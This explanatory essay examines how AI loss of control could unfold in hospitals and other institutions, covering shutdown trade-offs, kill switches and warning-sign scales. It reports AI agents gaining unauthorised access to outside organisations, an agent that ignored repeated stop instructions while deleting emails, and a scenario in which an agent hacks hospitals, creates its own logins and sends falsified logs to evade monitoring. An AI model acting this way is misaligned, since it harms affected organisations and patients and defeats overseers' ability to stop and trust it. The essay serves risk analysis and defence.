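Researchers have described two ways in which failures in hospitals, power grids and other critical institutions could add up to an irreversible loss of control, but nobody has shown that either is likely. In the first, AI systems gain so much access that one fault can cause a disaster. In the second, institutions keep working but stop needing people, and people lose their influence over them. If hospitals depended on AI, both outcomes would do more harm. The first would also become more likely, because people hesitate to switch off something that patients need.

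### A powder keg and a spark

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research make the first argument, which has five steps:

1. AI becomes more capable.
2. Economic and strategic pressure leads institutions to give it more important work and wider access.
3. Eventually some system has enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Stix and colleagues call this a "state of vulnerability" and compare it to sitting on a powder keg.
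4. Something goes wrong. Either the AI pursues goals that people didn't intend, or it simply breaks, which they call a "pure malfunction".
5. The result is a disaster that people can contain only with great difficulty, or not at all.

Their example of a pure malfunction comes from older GPT models. When users asked about one rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Nobody had foreseen this error. It was harmless in a chat window, but a prescription agent that confused two drug names the same way could kill someone.

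The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. The share of American hospitals with generative AI in their health records nearly doubled in a year, and Doctronic already wants to add riskier drugs to its list. The third step is much less certain. In 2025, Stix and colleagues understood experts to agree that AI wasn't yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, and they don't estimate how likely one is. They define the state of vulnerability as one where AI has enough access and capability for a fault to cause a loss of control, so the fifth step follows almost by definition. The dispute is over whether institutions will ever reach that state.

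Stix and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that society would never face a loss of control. That depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a triggering fault is 2% a year and stays there, the chance of at least one in 50 years is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

But if the yearly risk halves every year, the total stays below 4% however long people wait. Commercial aviation has become much safer over the decades, though people had many crashes to learn from, and nobody can learn from an irreversible disaster. Stix and colleagues doubt that the risk from AI will fall this way, because it changes whenever someone updates a system or widens its access. A hospital's good record with last year's version may be weak evidence that this year's is safe.

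They recommend keeping AI out of the state of vulnerability where possible. Otherwise, people would have to hold the danger in permanent "suspension" with testing, limits on the AI's actions, monitoring and emergency plans, which would be hard for a hospital that doesn't have enough staff to cover its night shift.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without any rogue AI or sudden fault. In its account, economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, so they can't neglect people too badly.

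The second reason is that replacing staff with AI removes people who might refuse a harmful order. If managers told forty pharmacists to let expensive prescriptions lapse, some would refuse and one might call a journalist. The prescription agent would comply. Nobody designed this safeguard and it doesn't appear in any safety plan, so its loss is easy to overlook.

Competition then spreads the change. A company that keeps people in every decision is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist this pressure will lose out. They also expect that losing influence in one area will weaken people's influence in other areas. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws, and a government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. At first, people might be comfortable but have little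 say. In the extreme case, they might be unable to afford food or energy in an economy that no longer depends on them.

This could happen even if each AI did exactly what its operator asked, so making individual systems reliable wouldn't be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

The argument assumes that institutions serve people largely because they need people. The main evidence is historical. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so existing institutions matter too. Hospitals also spend much of their effort on retired people, who have influence without jobs because they have votes and insurance. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that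 such rights last only as long as governments need citizens in general, and no country has yet tested that.

The premise that AI will replace most human work is also unproven. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of American national income has stayed around 60% for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while hospitals still needed most of their nurses, the nurses would keep their power to refuse.

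*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. In a hospital network, the disruptions might be a closed night pharmacy, a cancelled drill and a retired expert whom nobody replaced. None of these is a catastrophe alone, but together they could leave the network unable to cope when its AI fails.

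### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They call this their median prediction but give no probability for it. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades.

Their main reason is that a new capability doesn't change an institution by itself. As they explain in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, someone has to turn it into a product, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators may have to approve it. Each step gives people time to find problems and add ordinary safety controls.

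Hospitals provide evidence for both sides. They have been very quick to adopt tools that draft text, such as ambient documentation, but slow to give AI formal authority over treatment. Utah's first prescription pilot was still at the stage of full physician review after at least nine months. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but only if formal authority is what counts. An AI also gains authority when a pharmacist approves every dose without reading it, even though no regulator or committee decided to grant it.

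Slow adoption also doesn't protect a hospital from outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this for misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its workflow. The same is true of an AI agent that breaks in on its own. For example, the agent that got into Services Australia's Medicare portal was not one the agency had adopted.

They propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They list hospitals, schools and power grids among the institutions with weak cyber defences, and want to fund AI-assisted security tests there and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. They prefer this to strict government limits on which models companies may release, because such limits depend on a single barrier that could fail. They admit that the American government has done little about resilience so far. Most of their essay concerns misuse,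 but better defences would also help against an AI agent acting without human direction.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is, including some who consider it implausible. Given this disagreement, it makes sense for a hospital to choose precautions that are worth having whether or not a loss of control is likely, such as a fallback that also works in an ordinary outage.

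### More likely, or only more harmful?

A worldwide loss of control is unlikely to begin in a hospital, because hospitals have little computing power and don't develop advanced AI. If a hospital's prescription agent failed, the harm to its patients could be terrible, but it would probably remain local unless many hospitals used the same product. Hospitals are more likely to be harmed by a system that escaped elsewhere. Their dependence on AI would then make things worse, because patients would suffer both when the AI misbehaved and when someone turned it off.

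But dependence can also make a wider loss of control more likely by delaying the decision to stop. Suppose officials suspect that an AI system used in hundreds of hospitals is out of control. Let $p$ be the chance that they are right, $H$ the number of people who would die if they are right and leave it running, and $C$ the number who would die because of the shutdown itself. If they want to minimise deaths, they should shut it down when

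$$p \cdot H > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose, using made-up values, that $H$ is 10,000. If the hospitals have working fallbacks, $C$ might be 100, and officials should act once they are 1% sure. If the hospitals can't manage without the AI, $C$ might be 3,000, and officials should wait until they are 30% sure. In general, the more hospitals depend on the AI, the longer it is reasonable for officials to wait, which gives a dangerous system more time to spread.

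Dependence on AI systems also affects which incidents count as irreversible. If shutting down a system would kill thousands of patients, an otherwise manageable incident could meet the International AI Safety Report's test that regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes the extremely costly cases from the impossible ones and argues that the impossible ones call for investment in advance, mainly to restrict what an AI could attack.

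Most damage inside a hospital can be reversed, though sometimes slowly. Staff can rebuild records from backups in weeks, but training a radiologist in the United States takes about nine years after college. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. If medical students avoided radiology for ten years for this reason, hospitals couldn't quickly go back to having people read scans, however much they spent. They would depend on AI for many years, but not permanently, provided some radiologists were left to teach.

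Pendleton and colleagues point out another obstacle. AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, while the companies that supply them increasingly depend on AI. If a grid operator had to switch off the AI that helped it restore power, recovery could take longer for everyone, including hospitals.

Chin and colleagues offer a more hopeful view, in which people can keep control over what they care about, such as getting treatment, even without direct control over AI. To do so, they need "requisite variety", which is enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in their way. A hospital with spare pharmacists and a printed list of urgent patients has some of that capacity. Such a fallback saves lives in a shutdown and also lowers $C$, which lets officials act sooner.

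### Could the authorities cut the power?

If all else fails, a government might try to cut the electricity to an escaped system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a study from Brown University, conclude that American authorities couldn't do this both quickly and legally. They describe six responses, from the most precise to the crudest:

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
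|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it or revoke its logins | Developer or cloud provider | It has logins that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has been compromised |
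| 5. Force others to cut its network connections | Network companies and the data centre operator | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

Backup power makes it harder to shut down a data centre by cutting its grid connection. In two recent events, data centres kept running on their own supply after losing that connection. Authorities would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it could be running in many more places, and these are smaller and less visible. If the companies refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. They say current policy proposals concentrate on who should order a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out.

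In their scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it as an agent in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, and creates new logins for itself. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer that licensed the model cannot switch the agent off.

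A hospital in this position can only cut the agent off from the hospital's own network. Cutting the power at the data centre could harm the hospital, because such centres rent space to many customers, and one of them may supply the hospital's software.

The scenario is invented and deliberately moderate. Colgan and colleagues chose a system in an identifiable place because cutting the power would make little sense against an agent that could copy itself elsewhere faster than officials could act. The study therefore shows that cutting the power is a weak last resort even in the case that suits it best. The study covers only American law, and officials elsewhere may have broader powers.

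### Stop procedures and rehearsals

The companies that build the models can act sooner than a government. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

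The best part of the procedure is that staff must pause the agent unless they can clear it. Many organisations would let it keep running until someone proved a fault. A hospital could copy the pause rule for its prescription agent, though not for a ventilator.

Keeping control depends on the monitor detecting misbehaviour. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks in all ten trials and missed 20 in all ten. The attacks were designed for the test, so the figures don't show how much ordinary misbehaviour the monitor would miss, but they do show that an AI system can misbehave without the monitor flagging it.

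Some tools let the customer stop the agent. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the logins an agent needs. That would suit a hospital, as long as the agent hadn't obtained other logins. For the most extreme cases, the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, proposed AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. The chips would need stronger protection against tampering, and every country with access to them would have to cooperate.

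U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced a bill that would require a kill switch. Lieu's office calls the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic "warning shots". *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, opposes the idea. A compulsory switch does pose a danger to hospitals, because every hospital that relied on the model would lose it at the same moment if an attacker or a mistaken official used the switch. The law would therefore also need to address fallbacks.

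*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophic event. They think the most likely one is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

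This planning offers hospitals little help because, according to Curi, it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that would follow. Many insiders told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months. Their guess deserves some attention because they see unreleased systems, but a hospital shouldn't plan around the date. An exercise with the local utility would be more useful, because it could show what the hospital would do if the water stopped and its AI vendor was offline in the same week.

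### A scale for warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology has adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven signs of a possible loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. It also includes a scale for rating how serious the evidence is.

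| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and there is large-scale harm with few ways to contain it |

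The institute reports that all seven signs have already appeared in tests, research and real use, which implies at least Level 2. In March, Fortune (2026) reported a case that fits that level. An AI agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on keeping agents under control at Meta, began deleting her emails in bulk and kept going despite her repeated instructions to stop. She lost control only briefly, because she was able to shut the agent down.

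The incidents later in 2026 arguably reach Level 3. OpenAI's agents got into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, and Lieu's office notes that Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. The pattern is consistent and involves more than one developer. But these agents were in tests or internal use, and someone could argue that this isn't "real use", even though they affected real organisations. The scale also doesn't define terms such as "isolated" and "widespread" numerically, so two careful people could choose different levels.

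The bigger gap in the scale for hospitals is that, like the institute's definition, it does not cover passive loss of control. A hospital network could be at Level 0 and still be unable to switch off any of its AI systems.

### Early signs in a hospital network

Bollinger and colleagues pay more attention to institutions. They list 12 traces that outsiders might use to detect a loss of control, including purchasing records and budgets that show an institution's growing dependence. The experts they interviewed most trusted signs in an agent's output, such as work far beyond what the task requires, and least trusted its timing, because work at odd hours or inhuman speed is easy to imitate. Nobody has yet validated the list against confirmed cases of loss of control.

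Some of these traces translate to a network of hospitals that share a prescription agent:

| Early sign | Who could see it | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent collects far more data than a renewal needs | Pharmacists and the IT department | It looks thorough |
| A login appears that no employee created | The security team | Busy networks have many unexplained logins |
| The agent contacts an outside AI service it shouldn't need | The security team or cloud provider | It resembles ordinary traffic |
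| Reviewers almost never disagree, but audits still find errors | The medicines committee | Nobody compares the two figures |
| Budgets for AI rise while those for night staff and drills fall | The finance department or a regulator | It looks like efficiency |
| Several hospitals postpone a shutdown because they can't manage without the agent | The network's management or a regulator | Each hospital knows only about its own decision |

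Most of these signs have innocent explanations, and one strange login doesn't mean a hospital is losing control. The last sign, a postponed shutdown, is the most relevant to a wider loss of control. A hospital that postpones a shutdown once may have a good reason, such as a flu epidemic. But if five out of twelve hospitals do it in the same year, the network has probably become dependent on a system it can no longer stop safely.

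Nobody inside a single hospital is likely to notice this. The vendor might, but it has little reason to discourage customers from depending on its product. A regulator or a patient-safety organisation would be better placed to notice it if hospitals had to report postponed shutdowns as well as errors.

The network can also look for problems before anything fails by comparing its hospitals' fallback plans. Suppose each of the twelve hospitals would need two extra pharmacists to work without the agent, and every plan relies on the same staffing agency. If the agent failed everywhere at once, the network would need 24 pharmacists. If the agency could supply only ten, seven hospitals would have no workable plan, even though each plan looks sound by itself.
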